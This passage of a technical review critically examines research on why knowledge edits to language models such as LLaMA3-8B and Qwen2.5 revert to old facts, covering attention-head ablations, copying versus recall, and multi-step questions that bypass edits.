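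The claim that the old answer does not build up at the subject has weaker support. Xie and colleagues ranked both answers by their lens probability at the last subject token, in runs with the prefix, and found that the old answer consistently ranked below the new one in the earlier layers. But they did not compare the old answer's rank with its rank on the plain prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the prefix raised it. Geva and colleagues also found that, in unedited models, a low rank doesn't make an answer unavailable to attention. Paris could therefore rank well below New York at "Tower" and a later head could still read it. The patching result is better evidence because it measures how the subject's vector affects the output.

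### Attention layers that favour the old answer

To find what adds the old answer at the final position, Xie and colleagues used the lens to compare the input and output of each MLP and each attention output matrix. The old answer was less probable in the output than in the input in every MLP layer, but much more probable in some late attention layers, notably layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits. In the successful edits that Cao and colleagues traced, the middle attention layers instead weakened the old answer.

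The lens readings are less informative about MLPs than they appear. An MLP's input is a normalised copy of the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have written, while its output is only what that one layer adds. An MLP can therefore raise the score of Paris even if Paris is less probable in its output than in its input. The input to an attention output matrix is also hard to read, because it holds the results of the individual heads side by side, before the matrix has converted them into the form that the residual stream uses. The lens would probably miss Paris there. The readings are more useful for the output of a few late attention layers, which strongly favours the old answer.

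To test this, Xie and colleagues repeated the run with the prefix but zeroed the output of the attention layers that had stood out. They then copied vectors from this altered run into the plain run, as before. The old answer no longer overtook the new one at the final position, so these layers are necessary for the reversal, at least on average. Zeroing them is imprecise, though, because each attention layer of LLaMA3-8B contains 32 heads, most of which may have nothing to do with the old answer.

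### Picking out single heads

For a finer search, Xie and colleagues applied the lens to the output of each head separately. They call the result the latent original probability of the head, or LOPH:

$$\mathrm{LOPH}^{\ell,h} = P_{\mathrm{LL}}\big(o \mid W_O^{\ell,h}\, x^{\ell,h}\big)$$

Here $x^{\ell,h}$ is the vector that head *h* of layer ℓ gathers from the prompt, and $W_O^{\ell,h}$ is the part of the output matrix that converts it into the head's output at the final position. A LOPH of 0.5 means that this output would give the old answer a probability of 50% if it were the whole residual stream.

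Xie and colleagues treat heads with a LOPH above 0.1 as prominent. They describe the threshold as a compromise, because a higher one might miss important heads and a lower one might include irrelevant heads. Even 0.1 is hard to reach. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a word reaches it only if its score is about 9.6 points above the others, assuming the others are equal. LOPH therefore finds heads whose output is dominated by one word, but it can miss heads that support an answer together. For example, if ten heads each added one point to the score of Paris and nothing to any other word, each would have a LOPH of only about 0.00002, yet together they would add more to Paris than a single head at the threshold.

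Few heads stand out, and nearly all of them are in the last quarter of the network. After ROME edits to LLaMA3-8B, Xie and colleagues looked more closely at six of its 1,024 heads: L23H27 (head 27 of layer 23), L24H3, L27H20, L30H29, L31H6 and L31H7. After MEMIT edits, they examined five of the same six. In Qwen2.5-14B, eight of the ten heads are the same for both methods. In Qwen2.5-7B, four heads are the same, out of seven for one method and six for the other. Neither method changes attention matrices, so this overlap suggests that the heads function similarly whichever method made the edit, and perhaps functioned that way before any edit.

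### Removing the prominent heads

Xie and colleagues then ran the edited models on the prompts with prefixes and set the output of every head above the threshold to zero. For ROME edits in LLaMA3-8B, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.17% to 35.58%, while the new answer's rose only from 16.49% to 20.71%. The last column of the table is calculated from these averages, as explained below.

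| Model and method | Old answer: before, after | New answer: before, after | New answer if only the old answer's score had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 57.17, 35.58 | 16.49, 20.71 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 56.90, 37.36 | 15.68, 18.38 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.83, 36.52 | 11.84, 17.57 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.54, 32.40 | 12.21, 26.08 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.71, 39.99 | 13.99, 21.40 | 19.0 |
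| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.03, 37.25 | 13.79, 22.24 | 19.2 |

In every setting, removing the heads lowers the old answer's probability and raises the new one's, but the old answer remains more likely on average. The new answer comes closest in Qwen2.5-7B after MEMIT edits. In LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, the new answer gains only a fifth of the probability that the old answer loses. The rest goes to other words, whose combined probability rises from 26% to 44%.

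When removing the heads lowers the probability of the old answer, the new answer gains some automatically, because probabilities add up to one. If the heads only raised the score of the old answer, Paris, removing them would leave all other scores unchanged, and the new answer, New York, would keep its share of the probability that Paris doesn't take. In LLaMA3-8B, that share was 16.49 out of 42.83, or 38.5%, before the ablation. Afterwards, words other than Paris had 64.42% of the probability, so the same share would have given New York 24.8%. It reached only 20.71%, so removing the heads also lowered New York relative to other words. Either these heads carry part of the new answer as well, or zeroing them disturbs the prediction in general. The new answer gains more than this calculation predicts in Qwen2.5-14B, and in Qwen2.5-7B after MEMIT edits, so the heads there may have been suppressing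 it. These comparisons are rough, since the calculation should be made separately for each prompt.

Raising the threshold shows how concentrated the effect is. The table gives how many percentage points the old answer's probability falls when only heads above each threshold are set to zero.

| Model and method | Above 0.1 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 21.59 | 20.21 | 19.59 |
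| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 19.54 | 18.18 | 13.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 21.31 | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 25.14 | 15.60 | 9.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 15.72 | 9.00 | 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 17.78 | 8.16 | 5.93 |

In LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, the heads above 0.3 account for nearly the whole effect. In the Qwen models, more than half of the effect usually depends on heads between 0.1 and 0.3. Heads below 0.1 may well add more, but Xie and colleagues report no lower threshold. After MEMIT edits in LLaMA3-8B, the new answer also reached 19.88% when they removed only the heads above 0.3, slightly more than the 18.38% it reached when they removed all those above 0.1. This is another sign that some of the weaker heads also help the new answer.

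### Directions inside a head

To see how a head produces the old answer, Xie and colleagues split its output matrix into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition. Any matrix is a sum of terms that each respond to one input direction $v_i$ and write one output direction $u_i$, with a fixed strength $\sigma_i$. The head's output *z* is then

$$z = W_O\, x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\, u_i = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)$$

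The output directions $u_i$, called left singular vectors, are the same for every prompt, and only the amounts $\lambda_i$ vary. If a direction has a strength of 2 and the gathered vector *x* has a component of 1.5 along $v_i$, the head writes $3u_i$. On another prompt the component may be 0.1, and the head writes $0.2u_i$. A head in these models gathers a vector with 128 entries, so it has at most 128 output directions.

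Xie and colleagues removed one direction at a time from a head's output and recorded how far the old answer's lens probability fell. They kept the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest falls, about six or thirteen per head. Then they added up only these directions, in the amounts the head had used, and checked whether the old answer was among the top words when they read the sum through the lens. They call the share of prompts on which it was the decoding success rate. For ROME edits in LLaMA3-8B, these are the rates, in percent, for reaching the top five words:

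| Head | Old answer: 5%, 10%, 20% of directions | New answer: 5%, 10%, 20% of directions |
|---|---|---|
| L27H20 | 64.39, 71.97, 76.52 | 4.55, 3.79, 3.79 |
| L31H6 | 62.88, 73.48, 78.03 | 2.27, 1.52, 1.52 |
| L31H7 | 62.88, 71.97, 74.24 | 2.27, 3.03, 3.79 |
| L24H3 | 50.76, 62.88, 67.42 | 6.06, 4.55, 6.06 |
| L30H29 | 14.39, 16.67, 16.67 | 2.27, 2.27, 2.27 |
| L23H27 | 6.06, 9.85, 12.12 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

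For L27H20, about six of the 128 directions are enough to produce the old answer on nearly two thirds of the prompts. The Qwen models need more directions. In Qwen2.5-7B after ROME edits, 5% of the directions in head L23H11 produce the old answer on 28.57% of the prompts, and 20% of them produce it on 70.75%.

Xie and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the old answer, so the low rates for the new answer are not a fair comparison. To test whether the head could also produce the new answer, they would have had to choose another set of directions for it by the same rule. The differences between heads are more informative, because the selection favoured the old answer equally in all of them. In L23H27, the chosen directions still rarely produced the old answer. In L30H29, the rate stops at 16.67% however many directions they add, even when they count the top fifteen words. This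 head seems to write the old answer clearly on about a sixth of the prompts and hardly at all on the others.

Xie and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that certain singular vectors "encapsulate the original knowledge". A head has at most 128 output directions, too few for each of the thousands of facts it handles to have its own. Paris appears only when the head writes several directions in the right amounts, and those amounts come from the vector it has gathered from the prompt. The choice of Paris over Toronto therefore has to come from the prompt or from earlier layers, within the range of outputs that the fixed directions allow.

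Removing the selected directions during the run, while leaving the rest of each head's output in place, had the following effect on the average probabilities:

| Model and method | Old answer: before, then without 5%, 10%, 20% | New answer: before, then without 5%, 10%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 61.41, 52.80, 48.64, 43.41 | 16.12, 20.48, 22.65, 25.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 57.42, 48.61, 44.42, 39.30 | 17.05, 21.64, 23.48, 25.84 |
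| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 64.33, 55.91, 51.11, 45.46 | 11.93, 17.05, 19.44, 22.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 66.41, 61.83, 58.25, 52.98 | 15.72, 19.01, 21.31, 24.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 62.87, 56.94, 53.78, 49.62 | 17.39, 20.79, 22.69, 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 62.02, 55.24, 51.52, 47.06 | 15.64, 19.63, 21.77, 24.41 |

The old answer again remains more probable than the new one in every case. In LLaMA3-8B, however, removing a fifth of the directions helps the new answer more than removing whole heads did. After ROME edits, the new answer reaches 25.11%, compared with 20.71% when whole heads were removed, although the old answer also keeps more of its probability. The 25.11% is slightly above the 23.6% the new answer would reach if only the old answer's score had changed. The two experiments start from different probabilities, so they probably use different prompts. Even so, the contrast suggests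 that the remaining directions in these heads help the new answer, and that zeroing the whole head removes this benefit.

### Why the edit does not come back

With the prefix, the vector at "Tower" carries less information about New York, and ablating heads at the end of the network can't restore it. This could explain why the new answer gains so little in LLaMA3-8B. Xie and colleagues copied vectors only from the run with the prefix into the plain run. Copying the vector at "Tower" from the plain run into the run with the prefix, while also removing the late heads, would show whether the two effects together account for the failure.

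Paris may also reach the final position by other routes. Zeroing the prominent heads did not stop the old answer from overtaking the new one, but zeroing whole attention layers did, so the other heads in those layers may together contribute a good deal. Late MLPs may also contribute, since the lens readings don't rule this out.

Later layers may also compensate for the missing heads, as in the self-repair experiments on unedited models. Hochman and colleagues point to earlier work on backup heads, which do the same job as the main heads but become active only when something disrupts the main route. If such heads exist for the old answer, they would have a low LOPH in an ordinary run, so the search would miss them. The measured fall of about 22 points would then understate what the prominent heads contribute when intact. Recomputing the LOPH of the remaining heads after the ablation would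 test this, but Xie and colleagues do not report doing so.

The way Xie and colleagues selected the heads makes their ablation result weaker evidence. They chose heads whose output favoured the old answer, then removed them and measured the probability of that same answer. A fall was not guaranteed, because later layers could have cancelled or replaced the heads' output, but it was likely, as it would be for almost any answer that attention helps to produce. The selection of singular vectors is even closer to the final measurement, since it ranks directions by how much removing them lowers the old answer's lens probability. Xie and colleagues report no ablation of equally many random late heads or random directions, and they don't choose the heads on one set of facts and test them on another. Without such controls, the size of the effect is hard to judge, and part of it may come from the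 disturbance that any ablation causes.

The ablations show that these heads help bring the old answer back, and the result holds for two editing methods and three models. Xie and colleagues also find active late heads in models trained to forget a fact, so it is unclear whether the heads have a special role in reversals. The "controller" head that Yao and colleagues traced wrote one word before an edit and another after it. If L27H20 works the same way, it may write Paris when the prompt mentions Paris and New York when it doesn't.

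This matters for the remedies Xie and colleagues suggest, changing the weights of the later attention layers or steering their output. Steering has some support, since MEGA still worked on prompts that cast doubt on the new answer. Permanently weakening heads such as L27H20 is riskier, because Xie and colleagues removed them only on prompts with a prefix. Nobody knows whether the edit would still hold on the plain prompt without these heads.

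## Whether the heads recall the old fact or copy it from the prompt

Every prefix that Xie and colleagues used contains the old answer, so the late heads that write that answer may be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling a stored fact. Copying is especially plausible with the repetition prefix, because repeating "Apple" ten times gives no information about who employs Tim Cook.

Experiments on unedited models distinguish recall from copying by putting a false answer in the prompt. A head that copies from the prompt then supports the false answer, while a head that recalls the fact supports the true one.

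### Copying, recall and suppression in unedited models

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, then measured how much each head added to "Indonesian" and to "English". A few heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B favoured the true answer. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word raised the share of true answers to about 50%.

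However, a head can favour the true answer without containing it, by lowering the score of the false one. Suppose a head gives "Indonesian" an attention weight of 0.4, and its value contribution from that token is −3, so it lowers the word's score by 1.2. Multiplying the weight by five makes the head lower the score by 6 instead. If "Indonesian" led "English" by 4 points before the change, "English" now leads by 0.8, although the head has added nothing to the score of "English".

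Earlier studies disagreed about what such heads do. Ortu and colleagues called them "factual recall heads" and argued that they suppress the copying of false statements. McDougall and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, found that one of the same heads, L10H7 in GPT-2, suppresses copying in general. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, strengthened heads that favoured the true capital of a country in Pythia-1.4B, but the true answer never exceeded 20%.

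Campregher, Chen and colleagues repeated the main experiments in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) to settle the disagreement. They suspect that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick got a lower figure because they strengthened the heads' attention to every token, not just to the false word. Campregher's group tested each model on 10,000 prompts. The table shows how many of these GPT-2 completed with the true answer when the group multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by different factors. A factor of 1 leaves the attention unchanged.

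| Form of the false statement, then of the question | Factor 1 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| "Consider …", plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| "Many people know …", same form | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 | 15 |

Strengthening random heads in the same layers by up to a factor of 10 mostly left the false answer in place, so the effect depends on these particular heads. GPT-2 also copies far less when the statement and the question have different forms. The question prefix that Xie and colleagues use closely resembles the prompt that follows it, so if this kind of copying drives the reversals in edited models, rewording the question should reduce them.

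To test whether the heads specifically suppress false statements, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in the prompt with the true one. If the heads suppress only statements that conflict with what the model learned in training, strengthening them should then do little harm. But strengthening them by a factor of 10 reduced the share of true answers to below 70% in both models. Pythia-6.9B mostly output "the" or "also" instead. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true, as McDougall and colleagues had argued.

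Another check showed that many of the true answers were copies too. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". With the factor set to 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. So about five in six of its true answers came from prompts where it could have copied them from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B depended less on having the answer in the name. On prompts where the name didn't contain the answer, strengthening its heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

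Xie and colleagues selected heads whose own output strongly favours the old answer, which excludes any head that helps Paris only by lowering the score of New York. The selected heads could still be either copying Paris from the prompt or recalling it. Heads like L10H7 lower the score of a word that already appears in the prompt, so they would work against the reversal. Removing one of them should make Paris more likely, but a search for heads that write Paris would not find it.

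The words a head can write are an unreliable clue to whether it recalls a fact or copies it. Campregher and colleagues split the weights of several Pythia-6.9B heads into singular vectors and read each vector as words. L15H17, the head that most strongly favours the answer in the prompt, gave mainly grammatical words, while L20H18, which favours the true answer, gave places and languages. That fits a division between general copying and knowledge of a particular domain. But L24H5 also gave geographical words, and it favours the false answer when the question asks for a place and the true one when it asks for a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero. So finding city names in the vectors of L27H20, one of the heads that Xie and colleagues removed, would not show that it recalls where the Eiffel Tower is.

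### Prompts that raise doubt

If an edited model returns to the old answer when the prompt does not contain it, the model can't have copied it from the prompt. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) wrote two prompts that challenge the new answer. One leaves out the old answer, says that the answer must be something else, and asks the model to think again. The other states the old answer, asks for confirmation, and includes the reply that the user is right.

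Cao and colleagues compared ROME with MEGA on these doubt prompts, and *SAKE* (2025) reports the same two tests. The scores below are the percentage of ROME edits for which the model still gave the new answer.

| Model | Source | Old answer absent | Old answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Cao and colleagues | 36 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | *SAKE* | 33.33 | 14.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Cao and colleagues | 3 | 41 |
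| LLaMA2-7B | *SAKE* | 1.33 | 23.33 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the prompt that omits the old answer causes more failures than the one that states it, so copying can't explain all of them. But a failure here means only that the model didn't give the new answer, and it may not have given the old one either. According to *SAKE*, the prompt that omits the old answer often makes models repeat their input. That prompt also tells the model that its answer is wrong, so the model could respond with any other word.

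Ma and colleagues counted old answers, but their main results combine the two prompts. With ROME edits on Llama-2-7B-chat, the new answer appeared in 16.9% of the outputs and the old one in 40.7%. Across all the methods, models and datasets they tested, the old answer's highest rate on these prompts was 49.3%. If the figures are averages over the two prompts, rates below 50% would fit a model that gives the old answer almost only when the prompt states it, but separate figures for each prompt are needed to tell whether it does.

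These results may also depend on the model. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested edits against distracting prompts over several turns. On Llama2-7B, performance dropped sharply with every editing method as the turns increased, but ROME and MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B held almost steady.

### Contexts with the old answer removed

Ma and colleagues provide better evidence in another experiment. They removed the old answer from the subject's Wikipedia profile, which was about 300 words long, and placed the profile before the edit prompt. They then checked whether each answer appeared in Llama-2-7B-chat's output.

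| Text before the edit prompt | ROME: new, old | MEMIT: new, old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9, not reported | 99.9, not reported |
| Subject's profile without the old answer | 55.7, 26.3 | 81.2, 14.5 |
| The same, preceded by an unrelated profile | 51.7, 20.8 | 79.9, 12.0 |

The old answer thus returned for about a quarter of the ROME edits without appearing in the added text, so it can't have been copied from there. The extra unrelated profile did not make these reversals more common. The subject's name could still have contained the old answer, as it did in 29% of the CounterFact prompts that Campregher and colleagues used with Pythia-6.9B. The share may differ in Ma and colleagues' sample, which they did not restrict to facts the model knew, but their results don't rule out that many of the reversals came from such prompts.

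In a further test, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 chat with a model they had edited with MEMIT, and the model went back to the old answer in 38% of 50 conversations. This result is harder to interpret because the old answer may have been in the conversation before the model gave it. The researchers told GPT-4 not to suggest either answer, but also to finish by asking which of the two was right.

The remaining text can also point to the old answer indirectly. A profile of the Eiffel Tower without the word "Paris" would still mention the Seine. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* tested such clues using words linked to the old answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts, excluding any word in the fact itself. MEMIT edits succeeded 90.9% of the time without a prefix and 72.7% after sentences with rare words linked to the old answer. Success fell only to 88.0% with common words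 linked to the old answer or rare words linked to the new one. Edits therefore fail more often when the added text points more specifically to the old answer.

In one of the paper's examples, an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple, and the prompt begins by asking who is in charge of developing the iPhone. "iPhone" receives the most attention, and the logit lens shows "Apple" emerging in the later layers. No head can have copied "Apple", because the prompt doesn't contain it. But a head may have recalled who makes the iPhone, which the edit never changed, rather than who employs Tim Cook. Removing the old answer from the prompt therefore rules out copying, but the old fact has returned only if a head recalls it through the edited subject.

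### Answers that return after unlearning

Xie and colleagues also studied unlearning, in which a model is supposed to lose a fact without learning a replacement. They took 50 subjects from RWKU, an unlearning dataset, and trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each one to make text about it less likely. They kept questions that the trained model refused to answer. For each question, they found a suffix that brought the answer back, using GCG, a method that searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen output more likely. This left 50 questions about 26 subjects.

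As in the edited models, a few late heads strongly favoured the old answer. From every head with a LOPH above 0.02, Xie and colleagues removed the singular directions that contributed most to the old answer. Its average probability fell from 53.95% to 35.12% when they removed 5% of each head's directions, and to 28.97% when they removed 10%. The 25-point drop from removing 10% is nearly twice as large as any they found in edited models when removing the same share. But they used a LOPH threshold of 0.1 for the edited models, so this experiment probably involved more heads.

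The paper does not say whether the questions or the suffixes contain the answer. Even a suffix that doesn't state the answer could encode it, because GCG chose the tokens to produce that answer, whether or not they were readable. The drop in probability would then show only that the heads pass on information from the suffix.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix after the question can't change the vectors at the subject. The model therefore retrieves the same information there whether it refuses or answers. Either the suffix supplies the answer, or it helps the model use information that it still has. To find out which, one could train suffixes of the same length to produce a false answer. If this is just as easy and the same heads then write the false answer, the heads are probably getting the answer from the suffix. If true answers are much easier to produce,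 some of the forgotten information probably remains.

### Controls that would separate copying from recall

The simplest control for edited models is to put an unrelated object in the prefix. For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prefix would describe Rome instead of Paris. L27H20 and the other prominent heads are copying if they write Rome as strongly as they wrote Paris, and recalling if they still write Paris. If they write neither, that would suggest they recall Paris only when the prompt points to it. The test should measure the heads' outputs directly, because the model could still answer New York while the heads copy Rome.

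A second control would show which tokens the heads use, by splitting a head's contribution to Paris according to where it reads:

$$c(o) = \sum_{p \in \text{old answer}} \alpha_p v_p + \sum_{p \in \text{subject}} \alpha_p v_p + \sum_{p \in \text{rest}} \alpha_p v_p$$

Suppose a head adds 3 points to Paris, of which 2.5 come from the word "Paris" in the prefix and 0.3 from "Eiffel Tower". That head is mostly copying. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* reports that prefix words closely related to the old answer attract disproportionately high attention. This fits a head that reads from the prefix, but it doesn't show what the head writes. Blocking attention to "Paris", as Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, would test whether the model's answer depends on that word.

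Even this could miss some copying, because earlier heads may already have copied Paris from the prefix to "Tower". Patching results from Xie and colleagues suggest that such copying is a small part of the effect, since the vector at "Tower" alone did not bring Paris back. Also blocking attention from "Tower" to the prefix would test this directly.

The third control uses facts the model never knew. One could invent a tower, edit the model to place it in New York, and put the description of Paris before the prompt. Any return to "Paris" would have to come from the prompt, since the model has no old fact to recall. Xie and colleagues kept only facts the model knew, so their dataset can't provide this comparison. Ma and colleagues' data are suitable because, before editing, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the old answer on only 31.8% of CounterFact prompts, or 57.0% when they added instructions and worked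 examples. Comparing reversals between known and unknown facts would show how much the model's prior knowledge matters.

Ma and colleagues did compare facts by popularity, and the result gives some support to recall. On reworded prompts, ROME's success on the most popular subjects was about 14 percentage points below its average when they measured popularity by Wikipedia views, and about 21 points below when they counted the subject's links in Wikidata. Models tend to remember popular facts better, though the correlation is weak, at 0.1 to 0.3 for most relations. These prompts had no added text about the old answer, so stronger memories may make edits less reliable even when there is nothing to copy. But they measured success here, not reversals, and popular subjects may be harder to edit for other reasons.

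All three controls should also include the unedited model, because editing itself may change how much a model relies on its prompt. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) examines this for facts that nobody edited, comparing edited models with unedited ones and with similarly damaged ones. It finds that AlphaEdit's good scores on standard locality tests do not guarantee that a model will weigh its memory against a supplied document as it did before. The study concerns long series of edits, and a single edit may have much less effect. Still, if a head copies Paris more strongly after an edit, the edit may have strengthened copying without leaving more of the old fact to recall.

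## Multi-step and reversed questions that bypass the edit

In the failures described so far, the prompt names the edited subject, so the edited MLP acts on it, even if the model then gives the old answer or gives the new one where it doesn't belong. Other questions bypass the edit. If a question only describes the subject, the model may not identify it until after the edited layer. The edit then never writes the new answer, so the unedited layers above can supply the old fact without anything suppressing the new one.

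### One edit as step one and as step two

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in GPT-J, where an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edit uses PMET, a refinement of MEMIT that likewise changes MLP layers 3 to 8 at the last subject token, here "Spain".

The edited fact, Spain's capital, is the first step in the prompt "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" and the second step in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

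| Position and layers | Edited fact as step one | Edited fact as step two |
|---|---|---|
| Named place, layers 3–8 | "Spain" produces the edited key, and the MLPs write Hartford | "Barcelona" produces a different key, and the MLPs respond much as before |
| Final position, around layers 15–17 | Hartford arrives as the intermediate entity | Spain arrives as the intermediate entity |
| Final position, around layers 21–24 | Later layers recall the mayor of Hartford | Unedited layers recall Madrid |

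Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the final position of two-step questions in the unedited model and found that the intermediate entity peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer at layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the country directly, the country had no such peak there. A vector passes through each layer only once, so if Spain first appears at layer 15, it can't trigger an edit in layers 3 to 8.

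The intermediate entity can also form earlier, at the end of the phrase that describes it ("located" in the Barcelona question). *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) looked for it with PatchScope, which copies an internal vector into a new prompt and has the model describe it. In questions that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, the method first detected the entity at layer 6.3 on average at the end of the phrase, and at layer 13.2 at the final position. ROME edits layer 5 in this model, so the entity tends to form just too late for the edit to act on it.

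In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entity appears at the end of the phrase at layer 4.3 on average, and ROME again edits layer 5. The entity should therefore often be present early enough for the edit to apply, yet the edit still rarely works as the second step. Timing may not be enough, because the vector at "located" can represent Spain without producing the key that the editor recorded at the word "Spain", and the edited matrix responds only to the extent that the two keys overlap.

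### How often multi-step questions fail

Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL edited with ROME has 61.5% accuracy on single questions about edited facts and 12.5% on multi-step questions. They used MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with two to four steps in which edits change one or more of the facts needed to reach the answer.

Longer chains also give the model more chances to fail. If each step succeeded independently 61.5% of the time, a model would correctly answer 38% of two-step questions, 23% of three-step questions and 14% of four-step questions. With ROME edits, the actual figures were 17.8%, 9.8% and 8.5%. The comparison is rough because some steps use unedited facts, but it suggests that accumulated errors explain part of the gap.

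The position of the edited fact gives better evidence of bypass. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-J on about 300 two-step questions for each position:

| Model and question format | Edited fact as step one | Edited fact as step two |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, full questions | 50.62 | 41.72 |
| PMET, full questions | 64.29 | 2.93 |
| Unedited, sentences to complete | 20.31 | 18.63 |
| PMET, sentences to complete | 43.37 | 4.60 |

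The unedited model's scores count the old answers as correct, and the edited model's scores count the new ones. The two positions use different questions, but the unedited model's scores show that the questions in the right-hand column were only somewhat harder.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often GPT-J gave the old answer on the full dataset. When the edits came at the end of the chain, the rate went from 44.27% before editing to 41.85% afterwards. When they came at the start, it fell from 38.43% to 23.60%. The old answer stayed almost as common with edits at the end, which is consistent with the model bypassing them. Damage to multi-step recall alone should have made the old answer less common in both cases.

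Yao and colleagues compared ROME with WISE, which edits a late layer. A late edit should have the opposite weakness to ROME's, since the model may complete the first step of a question before it reaches the edited layer.

| Model | Method | Edited fact as step one | Edited fact as step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 16.66 | 7.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B | WISE | 49.85 | 67.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 10.57 | 8.33 |
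| Qwen2.5-7B | WISE | 8.33 | 33.59 |

The early edit does better as step one and the late edit does better as step two, so the result can't be due to one position always being harder. However, ROME's difference in Qwen2.5 is only about two percentage points. ROME also fails on more than 80% of the questions where the edited fact is step one, and this kind of bypass can't explain those failures.

Another test is to ask the model to write out its reasoning. Once the model has written "Spain", the word passes through the edited layers like any other token, so the edit should work. In GPT-J, such prompts raised PMET's accuracy on questions whose edited facts come at the end only from 6.52% to 11.91%, and the old answer remained about as common as before. This is weak evidence against a bypass, because GPT-J may have written the wrong intermediate step or none at all. Counting only the outputs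 that name Spain before giving its capital would be more informative.

### What the studies show about MLPs

When the answer depends on having the capital of Spain at the final position, some component above the edited layers has to supply it. Yao and colleagues confirmed that later layers use the intermediate entity represented at that position. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, they replaced the representation of France at the final position with one of China, which should change the answer to renminbi. Such replacements changed the answer as intended in 85% of cases in LLaMA3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. These results don't show whether MLPs or attention heads supplied the answer.

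Zhang and colleagues attribute it to deep MLPs. They lowered the scores of the intermediate entity's tokens in GPT-J's vector at the final position, then let the model continue. The answer became less probable when they did this in layers 17 to 19, but not when they lowered the score of an unrelated word. They then made the same change to the output of individual MLPs and reported an effect in layers 17 to 21.

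The MLP test is less convincing. By the paper's definition of the test, Zhang and colleagues altered the MLP's output and then read the answer's probability directly from that altered output. Lowering the score of "Spain" can lower that of "Madrid" simply because the model represents the two words by similar directions. Altering the MLP's input and measuring the change in its output would be a better test of whether the MLP uses Spain to retrieve Madrid.

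To fix this, IFMET adds a second edit to layers 16 to 20 at the final position, using a two-step prompt. In an ablation on GPT-J, multi-step accuracy was 15.94% with PMET and 28.38% with IFMET. Accuracy was 15.07% when the second edit used the two-step prompt in shallow layers, and 17.69% when it used a single-step prompt in deep layers. Most of the gain therefore requires both the deeper layers and the two-step prompt.

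This shows that deep MLPs can supply the new fact, but not that they had stored the old one. The work on localisation found that an edit can succeed in a layer that did not hold the original fact. Attention heads may also have supplied Madrid, since Geva and colleagues found heads whose weights map subjects directly to answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not intervene on heads.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines individual neurons in the deeper MLPs. It looks for the "query neurons" that Yu and Ananiadou described and the "value neurons" they activate, which promote the answer. Both are MLP neurons, although they share names with attention's query and value matrices. In GPT-J, removing the 100 strongest query neurons from layer 16 lowered performance on two-step questions by 46.2%, and removing those from layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons in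 layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. This suggests that some MLPs help the model use an intermediate entity without promoting the final answer themselves.

ACE edits the layers that contain the most important query and value neurons and leaves attention unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, it reached 58.24% accuracy on multi-step questions. Accuracy fell to 45.26% when Yang and colleagues skipped the three most important query layers, and to 34.68% when they skipped the two most important value layers. New values alone are therefore not enough in this model, although skipping any layer also makes the total edit smaller.

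The results for GPT-J are weaker. ACE averaged 46.45% and PMET 37.01%, but on chains with only one edited fact ACE scored 45.26%, below both PMET (49.26%) and MEMIT (64.30%). The paper also gives conflicting positions for the important layers in GPT-J. The main text places the value neurons in layers 28 to 30, but the model has only 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The appendix lists layers 26 to 28. These layer numbers can't be used to locate where GPT-J stores the second fact.

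### What they show about attention

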